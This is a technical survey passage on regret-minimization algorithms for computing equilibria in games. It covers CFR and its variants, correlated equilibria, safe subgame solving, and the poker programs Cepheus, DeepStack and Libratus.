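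*Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) showed that neither smoothing nor restarts are necessary. It analyzes a 2025 rule whose inventors had observed fast convergence without explaining it. In regret matching, one more round of regrets barely changes the strategy if the running totals are already large, so the size of the totals acts as an inverse step size. Li and Huang proved that under this rule the totals level off at a finite size, so the step size levels off too. The latest strategies then converge to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum game with a finite payoff table. Their proof of a linear rate also assumes that the equilibrium is unique and the final step size is small enough. They could determine the limit numerically in 184 of their 216 random games, and the step-size condition held in all 184.

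That rule evaluates the payoffs twice per round. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (Li and Huang, 2026) proves linear convergence for a version that needs only one evaluation. At its fastest, this version shrinks the error near equilibrium by a factor of √2 per round, or tenfold in about seven rounds.

Neither proof extends to games with several decisions in sequence, such as poker. But in Kuhn and Leduc poker, Li and Huang found that the growth of the running totals closely tracked NashConv. Using this growth to monitor progress between exact checks, they needed 126 times fewer best-response calculations in Kuhn poker, and 64 times fewer in Leduc, than if they had checked every iteration.

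### Coarse correlated equilibria

The proof that average strategies approach equilibrium relies on the two players' average payoffs adding up to zero. If the payoffs don't sum to zero, or if there are more than two players, low regret leads only to a weaker kind of equilibrium in the players' joint behaviour.

Imagine a mediator who draws a combination of actions $s$ from a joint distribution $q$ and privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by committing in advance to some fixed action $a$ while the others follow the mediator:

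$$\sum_s q(s)\,u_i(s) \;\ge\; \sum_s q(s)\,u_i(a, s_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and action } a,$$

where $s_{-i}$ is what the others do. If $q$ records how often each combination occurred in past play, the right side minus the left is exactly player $i$'s average regret for $a$. So when every player's regret vanishes, the record of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. There is no actual mediator, but the players all react to the same history, which can coordinate them.

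This set can contain very poor play. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) gives an example adapted from Viossat and Zapechelnyuk. The game is symmetric, so the table shows only the row player's payoffs.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
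| D | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Action B is the same as A with a fee of 1/3, and D is the same as C with that fee. B and D are therefore strictly dominated, meaning that another action does better whatever the opponent chooses. Suppose the players both choose B in half of the rounds and both choose D in the other half, so each earns 2/3 per round. A player who had always chosen A would have avoided the fee but matched the opponent only half the time, for an average of 1/2. The regret is therefore −1/6 for A, the same for C, and lower for B and D. So neither player has any regret, although both use only dominated actions.

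The separate averages are not a Nash equilibrium either. Each player's average is half B and half D. If the players drew from these mixes independently, each would earn 1/6, and either player could raise their own payoff to 1/2 by switching to A.

Regret matching would not get stuck in this example. The regret for A is always 1/3 higher than the regret for B, so once the largest regret falls below 1/3, B's is negative. The rule then stops playing B, as long as some other regret remains positive. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk proved that regret matching and a family of related rules abandon strictly dominated actions in every two-player game. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for learners that rarely choose actions with clearly worse records. Many actual learning rules therefore avoid dominated actions, even though the no-regret property alone does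 not guarantee this.

Learners that drop dominated actions still may not reach a Nash equilibrium. Lloyd Shapley devised a game in which each of three actions beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors, but the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 for a tie. The only equilibrium is to choose evenly at random. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk showed that under regret matching the players' averages either approach this equilibrium or keep moving around a hexagon. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proves that learners who keep up with a tougher benchmark, one that may change its action over time, are still guaranteed only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

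In *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) ran counterfactual regret minimization, which extends regret matching to game trees, for 20,000 iterations on a three-player version of Kuhn poker with five cards. The most that any one player could gain by deviating from the average strategies fell quickly for several hundred iterations, then rose significantly. A method that directly reduces the players' gains from deviating improved more slowly at first, but by the end no player could gain more than 0.0016 by deviating. Regret-based programs for six-player poker also lack a theoretical guarantee of reaching an equilibrium, so their strength has to be shown by playing.

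### Swap regret and correlated equilibria

Swap regret, a stricter kind of regret, rules out the dominated play in the table above. It compares what a player earned with what they would have earned by replacing each action with another, for example by playing A whenever they had played B, and C whenever they had played D. In the table, each of these replacements would have gained 1/3 per round in half of the rounds, so the average swap regret is 1/3, although the external regret is negative.

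If every player's swap regret vanishes, joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by disobeying the mediator, even after hearing the recommendation. In the example, a player who hears "B" knows that the opponent has heard "B" too and would gain 1/3 by choosing A, so the example is not a correlated equilibrium.

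In 1997, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found the first learning procedure that leads to correlated equilibria. Each player makes calibrated forecasts of the others' moves, meaning that events forecast with a given probability happen about that often, and plays a best response to the forecast. Hart and Mas-Colell replaced forecasting with a simpler rule. A player who last chose action $j$ calculates how much more they would have earned if they had chosen $k$ every time they chose $j$. They switch to $k$ with a probability proportional to this gain, and otherwise repeat $j$. The constant of proportionality is small enough to leave some chance of repeating $j$, because otherwise two mismatched players in a coordination game could keep switching together and never match.

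If all players use this rule, their joint play converges to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. If only one player uses it, an adversary who knows the rule can keep that player's swap regret positive. Hart and Mas-Colell also give a version that works against any opponent, but it requires solving a system of equations in every round.

Even in a correlated equilibrium, the players' average strategies, taken separately, may not form a Nash equilibrium. Neller and Lanctot describe a couple, Monica and Gary, who want to go out together but prefer different places. At the cinema Monica gets 2 and Gary gets 1, at the football game these payoffs are reversed, and if they go to different places both get nothing. They can toss a coin to decide where to go together. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, and each averages 1.5. But if they tossed separate coins, Monica would do better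 by always going to the cinema, and Gary by always going to the game.

Hart and Mas-Colell argue that simple learning rules can't be expected to reach Nash equilibria in every game. The players' shared history tends to correlate their choices, but a Nash equilibrium requires independent choices. The set of Nash equilibria is also mathematically complicated, while the correlated equilibria are the solutions to a list of linear inequalities.

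In two-player zero-sum games, minimizing external regret is enough to bring the average strategies to a Nash equilibrium, so the stricter kind of regret isn't needed. For a player with $m$ actions, tracking external regret also takes only $m$ running totals, while Hart and Mas-Colell's switching rule takes $m(m-1)$.

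## Counterfactual regret minimization

Regret matching keeps a running total for every choice a player could have made, which in a game with a single payoff table means one total per action. But in poker, a player chooses among plans that specify an action at every information set, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of information sets. The second player in Kuhn poker has six information sets with two actions each, which makes 2⁶ = 64 plans. In Leduc hold'em, each player has 468 information sets with at least two actions each, which makes at least 2⁴⁶⁸ plans, a number with 141 digits.

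Zinkevich and colleagues avoided this problem with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which keeps one total for each action at each information set. Leduc needs fewer than 3,000 totals for both players together. The linear programs that researchers usually used until then also grow only in proportion to the size of the game tree, but hold'em had to be shrunk to about 10⁷ states before they could be used. Zinkevich and colleagues used CFR to solve a version with 1.65 × 10¹² states.

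### Regret at one information set

Let $\sigma$ be the strategies that both players are using, and let $I$ be an information set where player $i$ must act. For each situation $h$ in $I$, let $\pi_{-i}^{\sigma}(h)$ be the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to $h$, leaving out the player's own choices. The counterfactual value of action $a$ is

$$v_i^{\sigma}(I,a) \;=\; \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}^{\sigma}(h)\, u_i^{\sigma}(h,a),$$

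where $u_i^{\sigma}(h,a)$ is the player's expected payoff from taking $a$ in situation $h$ if everyone then follows $\sigma$. The value of the whole information set, $v_i^{\sigma}(I)$, is the average of these values under the player's current mix of actions.

The value is counterfactual because it assumes the player was trying to reach $I$. A player who currently always bets K still has to learn how to respond to a bet after checking K, because otherwise the player would have no sound estimate of what checking K is worth.

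The cumulative counterfactual regret after $T$ iterations is

$$R^T(I,a) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, v_i^{\sigma^t}(I,a) - v_i^{\sigma^t}(I) \,\big],$$

and the next strategy follows from regret matching at each information set:

$$\sigma_i^{T+1}(I,a) \;=\; \frac{\max(R^T(I,a),\,0)}{\sum_{b}\max(R^T(I,b),\,0)} .$$

If no total is positive, the player chooses evenly among the actions.

### An update by hand

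Suppose both players in Kuhn poker start by choosing every action with probability 1/2. The second player holds J and the first player has just checked. The first player must hold Q or K. Each deal has probability 1/6 and the first player checks half the time, so each of the two situations has weight 1/12.

Checking J always loses 1. Betting wins 1 if the first player folds and loses 2 if the first player calls, for an average of −1/2. The counterfactual values are therefore 2 × 1/12 × (−1) = −1/6 for checking and 2 × 1/12 × (−1/2) = −1/12 for betting. The current mix is worth −1/8, halfway between them. The regret is −1/24 for checking and +1/24 for betting, so the second player will bet J every time in the next iteration.

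CFR makes the same calculation at all twelve information sets, so the first player's strategy changes too. The next table shows three iterations for the second player holding J.

| Iteration | Second player bets J | First player checks Q or K | First player calls with Q or K | New regret (check, bet) | Running totals (check, bet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/24, +1/24 | −1/24, +1/24 |
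| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | −1/24, +1/24 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | +1/12, 0 | +1/24, +1/24 |

In the second iteration, the first player bets every hand. The second player never acts after a check, so the weights are zero and the totals stay the same. In the third iteration, the first player sometimes checks Q and K and then calls every bet, so bluffing loses 2 when checking would have lost 1. The two totals are now equal, so the second player will bet J half the time in the fourth iteration.

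The strategies keep swinging like this, but their average approaches the equilibrium, in which the second player bets J one time in three. CFR therefore returns the average strategy. At each information set, it weights each iteration's strategy by the probability that the player's own earlier actions in that iteration lead there.

### Why local regrets are enough

It isn't obvious that a player can learn a good plan by treating each information set separately, since what a player should do at one of them depends on what they will do later. An identity connects the two. If player $i$ switches from $\sigma_i$ to any other strategy $\sigma_i^*$ while the opponent's strategy stays the same, the gain is

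$$u_i(\sigma_i^*,\sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) \;=\; \sum_{I} \pi_i^{\sigma^*}(I) \sum_a \sigma_i^*(I,a)\,\big[\, v_i^{\sigma}(I,a) - v_i^{\sigma}(I) \,\big],$$

where $\pi_i^{\sigma^*}(I)$ is the probability that the player's own choices under $\sigma_i^*$ allow the game to reach $I$. Averaging over all iterations turns the differences in brackets into $R^T(I,a)/T$. Each $\pi_i^{\sigma^*}(I)$ lies between 0 and 1, so the sum cannot exceed the total of the largest positive regrets. This gives the theorem of Zinkevich and colleagues that a player's average overall regret $e_i$ satisfies

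$$e_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{I} \max_a \max\!\big(R^T(I,a),\,0\big) \;\le\; \frac{\Delta\,|\mathcal{I}_i|\,\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt{T}} .$$

Here $|\mathcal{I}_i|$ is the number of the player's information sets, $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs and $|A|$ is the largest number of actions at any information set. The second inequality follows from applying the regret-matching bound at each information set. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies therefore approach a Nash equilibrium.

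The identity requires perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have done or seen. Without perfect recall, one information set could contain situations that follow different choices by the same player, so the single probability $\pi_i^{\sigma^*}(I)$ would not exist.

The bound is very loose. In Kuhn poker it is 4 × 6 × √2/√T, or about 34/√T, so after 4,096 iterations it guarantees only that exploitability, averaged over the two seats, is below 0.53 antes per hand. Even choosing every action at random does better, with an exploitability of 11/24, or 0.46, according to *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026). In the same paper's runs of CFR, exploitability averaged 0.016 after 256 iterations and 0.0036 after 4,096, the latter almost 150 times smaller than the bound. The rate of improvement was close to the prediction, since 16 times as many iterations cut exploitability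 by a factor of 4.5, compared with a predicted factor of √16, or 4.

### Faster versions

Most later versions of CFR change how the running totals carry over from one iteration to the next. CFR⁺, which Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014, resets negative totals to zero, as regret matching⁺ does. In the table above, it would have reset the total for checking J from −1/24 to zero after the first iteration. If the first player's moves had stayed the same, that total would have reached 1/12 after the third iteration, and the second player would have bet J one time in three. CFR⁺ can therefore return to an action that has long done badly as soon as the action starts to do well, because there is no large negative total to offset first. It also gives later iterations more weight in the average.

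Discounted CFR, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2019, shrinks the regret totals before adding the new regrets. In iteration $t$ it multiplies positive totals by $(t-1)^{\alpha}/((t-1)^{\alpha}+1)$. With $\alpha = 2$ the factor is 1/2 in the second iteration and 100/101 in the eleventh, so the method mainly discounts the earliest iterations, when both players were choosing almost at random. Negative totals have a separate exponent.

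Predictive CFR⁺ assumes that the next regrets will equal the last ones. It adds the last regrets a second time before choosing a strategy, then removes the extra copy from the totals. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proposed adding only half of the predicted regrets. It compared six versions on fifteen games: Kuhn poker, three sizes of Leduc, four of liar's dice, two of the bidding card game Goofspiel, a pursuit game, Battleship and three endgames from no-limit hold'em. The targets were exploitabilities of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. At least three versions reached the target in 33 combinations of game and target. The table counts how often each version finished first or in the top three by running time, including ties.

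| Version | What it does with the totals | First | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half prediction | adds half the last regrets as a forecast | 14 | 30 |
| One-third prediction | adds a third of them | 10 | 24 |
| Predictive CFR⁺ | adds all of them | 5 | 21 |
| Predictive discounted CFR⁺ | adds all of them and discounts old totals | 3 | 11 |
| Increasing-regret predictive CFR⁺ | adds all of them and keeps the overall size of the totals from shrinking | 0 | 9 |
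| Discounted CFR⁺ | discounts old totals and resets negative ones | 5 | 8 |

The ranking depends heavily on the game. In the pursuit game, full prediction needed more than 300 times as many iterations as half prediction to reach 10⁻⁹, while in Battleship, half prediction needed almost three times as many as full prediction. Discounted CFR⁺ finished in the top three least often, but it was the fastest on all three hold'em endgames, so it may still be the best choice for a poker program.

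All six versions in the comparison alternate: the second player's update uses the first player's new strategy instead of the old one. In *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, Li and Huang (2026) put the usual gain from alternation at one to two orders of magnitude and call it largely unexplained. A common explanation is that seeing the opponent's new strategy works like an accurate forecast. Li and Huang tested this on a family of two-action games by giving the second player the same information as a temporary forecast. NashConv was 5 to 154 times higher than with true alternation, where the information stays in the regret totals.

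Alternation can even decide whether the latest strategies converge. Nguyen and colleagues built a version of rock-paper-scissors with a useless fourth action. With half prediction, the latest strategies converge to equilibrium under alternating updates, but under simultaneous updates their NashConv stays at about 0.58 or more in the long run. They also proved that in games with a single payoff table, half prediction with alternation shrinks the error of the average strategies in proportion to $1/T$, much faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. The proof does not cover the game trees in their experiments. No general guarantee is known for full prediction with alternation, even in games with a single payoff table.

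Better use of hardware also helps. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) compared a parallel program with PokerRL, an efficient open-source program, on a small 93-node endgame. In equal time, the parallel program reached about one-seventh of PokerRL's exploitability with both discounted and predictive CFR.

### Sampling the tree

Each iteration of basic CFR visits the whole game tree. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* notes that even a moderate number of these passes is infeasible for full-size poker. Monte Carlo CFR visits only a random part of the tree each time and corrects for the sampling.

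Zinkevich and colleagues already sampled the cards in 2007, drawing one sequence per iteration and updating only the 6,378 of 57 million information sets that could occur with it. Their program ran about 750 iterations per second on one processor core. After 200 million iterations, it had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, but its exploitability was below 13 mbb/g in the simplified game it was solving.

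External sampling tries every action of one player and samples the deal and the opponent's actions. Outcome sampling follows a single line of play to the end. To keep the estimates correct on average, it divides each payoff by the probability of having sampled it. If a line of play comes up once in a thousand samples, its payoff counts a thousand times when it does. Outcome sampling can learn from played hands alone, without a simulator to try other actions from the same position, but its estimates are very noisy.

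### Replacing the table with a neural network

Sampling saves time but not memory, since the program still stores totals for every information set. Limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, each with at least two actions. Storing a regret total and an average for each action, at four bytes per number, would take at least five petabytes if equivalent suits were not treated alike.

Deep CFR, from 2019, trains a neural network to estimate total regrets. It stores sampled regrets from all iterations and retrains the network on them each iteration. This works for basic CFR, where the total is a plain sum, and for a version that gives later iterations more weight. It doesn't work for CFR⁺ or its successors, because resetting a total to zero depends on its value at that moment, which a sum over old samples can't reproduce.

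In *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) solved this by training each new network on the previous network's output. They take the old estimate, reset it to zero if it is negative, discount it, and add the new sampled regret. They also leave out the opponent's probability of reaching the information set, because it can differ by orders of magnitude between information sets and networks have trouble learning values on such different scales. Another network estimates the value of each position, which reduces the sampling noise.

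Xu and colleagues tested the method on eight small and medium-sized games, using four random seeds for each. In most of these games, it reached low exploitability faster than two earlier neural versions of CFR. In flop hold'em, a larger poker game with fewer betting rounds than Texas hold'em, they could measure only winnings against five rule-based programs. The two versions of the new method won an average of 11.6 and 11.3 chips per hand, while the two earlier methods lost 7.8 and 2.0.

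### Solving a smaller game instead

The older way to save memory is abstraction, which groups hands and has the program treat all hands in a group alike. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted private hands into ten equal groups by strength, split each group into ten again after the next public cards, and so on through all four rounds. They measured strength by the expected square of the final chance of winning, which favours hands that could turn out either very good or very bad. A hand certain to end with a 50% chance of winning scores 0.25, while one equally likely to end up unbeatable or hopeless scores 0.5.

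After two billion iterations, CFR's strategy had an exploitability of 2.2 mbb/g in this smaller game. This is a poor guide to its exploitability in real hold'em, where opponents can tell apart hands that the program cannot. Johanson and colleagues later computed exploitability in the real game and found that an equilibrium of one of their smaller abstractions could lose 267 mbb/g.

The abstraction can express strategies that are less exploitable in real hold'em than its exact equilibrium. Johanson and colleagues solved the same smaller game again after raising the winner's payoff by 4%. In real hold'em, the solution to this altered game had an exploitability of 261 mbb/g, compared with 267 for the original solution. They suggest that the change may mask some of the errors that abstraction causes.

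Finer abstractions usually make the resulting strategy less exploitable, but this isn't guaranteed. Earlier researchers had found that splitting hands into finer groups in a toy poker game could make the strategy dramatically more exploitable. Johanson and colleagues looked for the same effect in limit hold'em, but with all four ways of grouping hands they tested, exploitability fell as the abstraction grew. Three of the four discarded the hand's groupings from earlier rounds, which leaves memory for finer groups in the current round. Discarding them violates the assumption of perfect recall, so the regret theorem no longer applies, even within the smaller game.

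### The case for policy-gradient self-play

Policy-gradient methods are a simpler way to train a network. The program plays against itself, estimates whether each action did better or worse than its average choice, and adjusts the network to make the better actions more likely. It needs no table of regrets and no average strategy. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) points out that these methods are attractive in games such as Stratego or the Chinese card game Dou Dizhu, where CFR struggles with the amount of hidden information, the length of play and the number of actions.

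Researchers long thought that these methods failed in games with hidden information. A program that learns to beat its current self can cycle through rock, paper and scissors without ever becoming less exploitable. Rudolph and colleagues argue that the remedy is simple. Magnetic mirror descent, a policy-gradient method from 2023, chooses each new strategy $\pi$ at an information set to maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) \;-\; \alpha\,D(\pi \,\|\, \rho) \;-\; \frac{D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)}{\eta}.$$

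The first term is the expected payoff, where $q(a)$ is the value of action $a$. $D$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the second term keeps the strategy close to a fixed one, $\rho$, which is often uniformly random. The third term limits the change from the current strategy $\pi_t$. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method in reinforcement learning, has components with similar effects. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that PPO had done badly in earlier comparisons because nobody had tuned it properly, and in particular that it needs more randomness here than in single-player problems.

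They tested this with over 7,000 training runs on five games where exploitability can be computed exactly. PPO, magnetic mirror descent and a related method matched or beat four methods designed for games with hidden information, including the CFR-based ESCHER. Later work has taken up the idea, including *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026), which starts from two versions of PPO with an added pull towards a reference strategy.

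Fan and Farina then found a source of noise specific to such games. PPO estimates an action's value partly from what happens afterwards, including actions the players choose at random. In chess this randomness can fade as a program improves, but in poker the players must keep randomizing, so the noise remains. Fan and Farina average over the possible later actions instead of using only the sampled ones. In three games with 23 to 52 million information sets each, this cut exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned policy-gradient methods. Their program also won 33 ± 19 mbb/g against Slumbot, a no-limit hold'em program based on CFR, but they don't consider this a decisive win.

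A policy-gradient method has also reached lower exploitability than CFR in a game small enough for a full table. *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) studies a three-round takeover auction with about 6,655 states, in which one such method reached an exploitability of 0.0007, lower than exact CFR reached within the computing budget shown. But CFR would have continued to improve with more iterations, and PPO was much less reliable, averaging 0.031 with a standard deviation of 0.029 over five seeds.

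Policy-gradient methods also have weaker guarantees. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, gave the first proof that such a method approaches equilibrium in these games. The proof shows only that the best strategy found so far gets close to the equilibrium of a slightly altered game that rewards randomness. Fan and Farina have no convergence theorem for their neural version. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that reinforcement learning can settle on a poor strategy without any sign of a problem. In a game too large for computing an exact best response, the failure might go unnoticed. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of fast game simulators, still treats cycling as a problem that self-play makes worse.

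The experiments don't show which approach is better for large games. Xu and colleagues found that two policy-gradient methods from 2018 did well in Kuhn poker but badly in more complex games, and they didn't test PPO or magnetic mirror descent. Rudolph and colleagues finished their comparison before the new neural versions of CFR appeared. Fan and Farina compared their method's exploitability only with that of other policy-gradient methods. For games small enough to store in a table, Rudolph and colleagues themselves describe CFR as the gold standard.

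## Poker programs built on equilibrium

Between 2015 and 2019, researchers took these methods from small test games to full-size hold'em. Cepheus stores a complete near-equilibrium strategy for two-player limit hold'em. Two-player no-limit is too large for that, so DeepStack and Libratus computed much of their strategy during play, and Pluribus did the same in six-player games. Only Cepheus has a known exploitability. The evidence for the other three consists of match results and theorems whose conditions the programs met only in part, or not at all.

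### Cepheus

In 2015, Michael Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Oskari Tammelin announced that they had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em. They ran CFR⁺ on the full game, with no abstraction beyond merging hands that differ only in their suits. The run took 1,579 iterations over 68 days on 4,800 processor cores. They then computed an exact best response to the resulting program, Cepheus, and found an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. Hyperborean.IRO, one of the strongest programs of 2010, had an exploitability of 135 mbb/g.

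"Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" calls the game "essentially" solved because a perfect counter-strategy can still win slightly from Cepheus. Its threshold for "essentially" is based on a person who plays that counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of one hand of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over 61 million hands has a standard error of 5/√61,000,000 big blinds, or 0.64 thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g). To be 95% confident of being ahead, the player would need an edge of 1.64 standard errors, or 1.05 mbb/g, which is slightly more than Cepheus gives up.

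The computation also put the game value, the dealer's expected winnings under equilibrium play, between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g. Being the dealer is therefore worth about ninety times as much as knowing Cepheus's entire strategy.

### Why a subgame can't be solved on its own

A chess program can choose a good move without knowing how the position arose. In poker, a subgame is everything that can follow a given sequence of bets and public cards, and the right strategy inside it can depend on payoffs outside it. This complicates the approach of computing a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, called a blueprint, and then solving the current subgame in more detail during play.

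Brown and Sandholm demonstrate this in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* with a game called Coin Toss. A fair coin is tossed, and only the first player sees how it lands. The first player can then sell the coin or play. Selling earns $0.50 if the coin landed heads and loses $0.50 if it landed tails. If the first player plays, the second player guesses how the coin landed. The first player wins $1 if the guess is wrong and loses $1 if it is right.

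If the second player guesses heads with probability $q$, the first player's expected payoff from playing is $1-2q$ when the coin lands heads and $2q-1$ when it lands tails.

| Probability of guessing heads | Playing with heads | Playing with tails | First player's best plan | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$1 | $1 | sell heads, play tails | $0.75 |
| 0 | $1 | −$1 | play heads, sell tails | $0.25 |
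| 1/4 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | indifferent | $0 |

The first player can average zero by always selling, so guessing heads a quarter of the time is optimal. If we swap the two selling prices, the optimal probability becomes 3/4, even though the guessing subgame is unchanged. The optimal probability therefore can't be computed from that subgame alone.

The naive method, which Brown and Sandholm call unsafe subgame solving, tries to avoid this problem by assuming that both players have followed the blueprint so far. Suppose that in the blueprint the first player plays three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. After seeing the first player play, the second player uses Bayes' rule to put the chance of heads at (3/4)/(3/4 + 1/2) = 3/5, so the best guess is always heads. But a first player who anticipates this will sell with heads and play only with tails, earning $0.75 on average.

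The blueprint was less exploitable than that. In Brown and Sandholm's example, the second player's half of the blueprint is to guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeit $1. Forfeiting is an obvious blunder, but a best response to this strategy earns only $0.50. The program replaced it with a strategy that would be optimal if the mix of hands entering the subgame stayed fixed. The opponent is free to change that mix, so exploitability rose by half. Brown and Sandholm found that the method nevertheless sometimes produces strategies with low exploitability.

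### Safe subgame solving

An earlier remedy, re-solving, offers the opponent a way out of the subgame. It has four steps.

1. For each hand the opponent might hold at the start of the subgame, compute the most it could earn from there against the blueprint. In Coin Toss this is 0 with heads and $0.50 with tails.
2. Set up a new game that deals these hands with the probabilities that follow from the cards and the program's own actions, ignoring the opponent's choices. Here heads and tails each get 1/2.
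3. Let the opponent, after seeing its hand, either take the amount from the first step or enter the subgame.
4. Solve the new game and use the program's side of the solution.

The program could always repeat the blueprint, which would make entering worth no more to the opponent than opting out. A solution must do at least as well for the program. Since the opponent can also opt out with every hand, the solution must make entering worth no more than the opt-out payment for each hand separately. In Coin Toss, that means $1-2q \le 0$ and $2q-1 \le 0.5$, so the second player guesses heads with a probability $q$ between 1/2 and 3/4. The first player's best response then earns between $0.25 and $0.50, depending on which solution the program finds, and never more than it earned against the blueprint.

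The same limit holds for the whole game. A best-response calculation works back up the tree by taking maxima and weighted sums, so if no value at the top of the subgame has risen, the value at the root can't have risen either. If the solver is imprecise and the opponent can earn $\delta(I)$ more than the opt-out payment with hand $I$, then

$$\text{added exploitability} \;\le\; \sum_I W(I)\,\max(\delta(I),0),$$

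where $W(I)$ is the probability that the cards and the program's own actions lead there. These weights add up to at most 1, so the added exploitability cannot exceed the largest single error.

This only keeps the strategy from getting worse, since the blueprint, including the forfeits, is one of the permitted solutions. A 2016 method called Maxmargin instead looks for the largest improvement it can achieve against every hand at once. It guesses heads with probability 5/8, which lowers the first player's best result from $0.50 to $0.375.

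Brown and Sandholm's improvement, reach subgame solving, accounts for what the opponent gave up to reach the subgame. Against the blueprint, a first player with heads earns 0 by playing and $0.50 by selling, so playing gives up $0.50. The second player can therefore let the value of playing heads rise to $0.50 without making it better than selling. This reduces the lower limit on $q$ from 1/2 to 1/4, which allows the optimal strategy.

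A program must divide a gift among the subgames it applies to. Suppose a public random event sends play to one of two identical guessing subgames with equal probability. The program, as second player, could safely let heads earn $1 in one of them, because that raises the average value of playing heads only to $0.50. If it did the same in both, playing heads would earn $1 and beat selling. The program also has to estimate the gift's size cautiously, since solving the selling branch in more detail might show that selling was worth less than the blueprint suggested.

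### DeepStack

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) uses no blueprint and re-solves the game every time it has to act. During a hand, it keeps two lists. The first is its own range, which is the probability that it holds each possible pair of cards given its actions so far. The second is the amount the opponent could expect with each possible hand, which serves as the opt-out payment in the next re-solve.

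After its own action, DeepStack updates its range by Bayes' rule and takes new opponent values from the solution it has just computed. After a public card, it removes impossible hands from its range and looks up the opponent values for that card. After the opponent's action, it leaves both the range and the values unchanged, so it never needs to estimate the opponent's range or round an unusual bet to a predefined size.

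Re-solving to the end of the game would take far too long, so DeepStack searches only a few actions ahead and estimates what follows. Unlike a chess program, it can't assign each position a single value, because a hand's value depends on which other hands both players might hold. In Coin Toss, playing tails is valuable only if the second player expects heads. DeepStack therefore gives a neural network the pot size, the public cards and both players' ranges, and the network returns a value for every hand each player could hold. Moravčík and colleagues trained one network on 10 million random situations after the fourth public card, and another on a million situations after the third.

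They proved that if the network's error is below $\epsilon$ and each re-solve uses $T$ iterations of CFR, then

$$\text{exploitability} \;<\; k_1\epsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the game. The theorem assumes that the lookahead includes every legal bet. To act within five seconds on one graphics card, DeepStack considers only folding, calling, going all-in, and two or three other bet sizes, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this voids the guarantee. The theorem explains why the design is sensible, but it gives no figure for the exploitability of the program that played.

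In late 2016, 33 professionals played about 44,000 hands of no-limit hold'em against DeepStack. DeepStack won 492 milli-big-blinds per game (mbb/g), or 486 after the AIVAT correction for luck. Of the eleven players who completed the 3,000 hands asked of them, it beat ten by a statistically significant margin. The professionals as a group lost about two-thirds of the 750 mbb/g that a player loses by folding every hand. Few of them specialised in two-player games, and such a large margin reflects their weaknesses as well as DeepStack's strength.

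Local best response, a limited search for winning replies, is more informative about exploitability. It won over 3,000 mbb/g from each of four abstraction-based programs, including leading entrants from the 2016 competition, but found no way to beat DeepStack. DeepStack could still have weaknesses that this search missed.

### Libratus

In January 2017, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus played 120,000 hands over twenty days against four of the best heads-up no-limit players, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. The four players divided $200,000 according to their results. Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/g) and finished ahead of each of them.

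Libratus computed its blueprint by running a sampling version of CFR on an abstraction of the game. It played from this blueprint in the first two betting rounds, where the abstraction was detailed, and switched to safe subgame solving in the third. Earlier programs rounded a bet size missing from the abstraction to a similar one, which left them with the wrong pot size. Libratus instead solved a new subgame that included the actual bet, and did so again after later bets. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving, and found it much less exploitable than rounding.

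During the day, Libratus recorded its opponents' early bets that were far in size from those in the abstraction. At night, its third component computed responses to the most important of these bet sizes and added them to the blueprint. It didn't model the players or exploit their habits. The humans' attempts to find gaps only determined where Libratus refined its approximation of equilibrium next.

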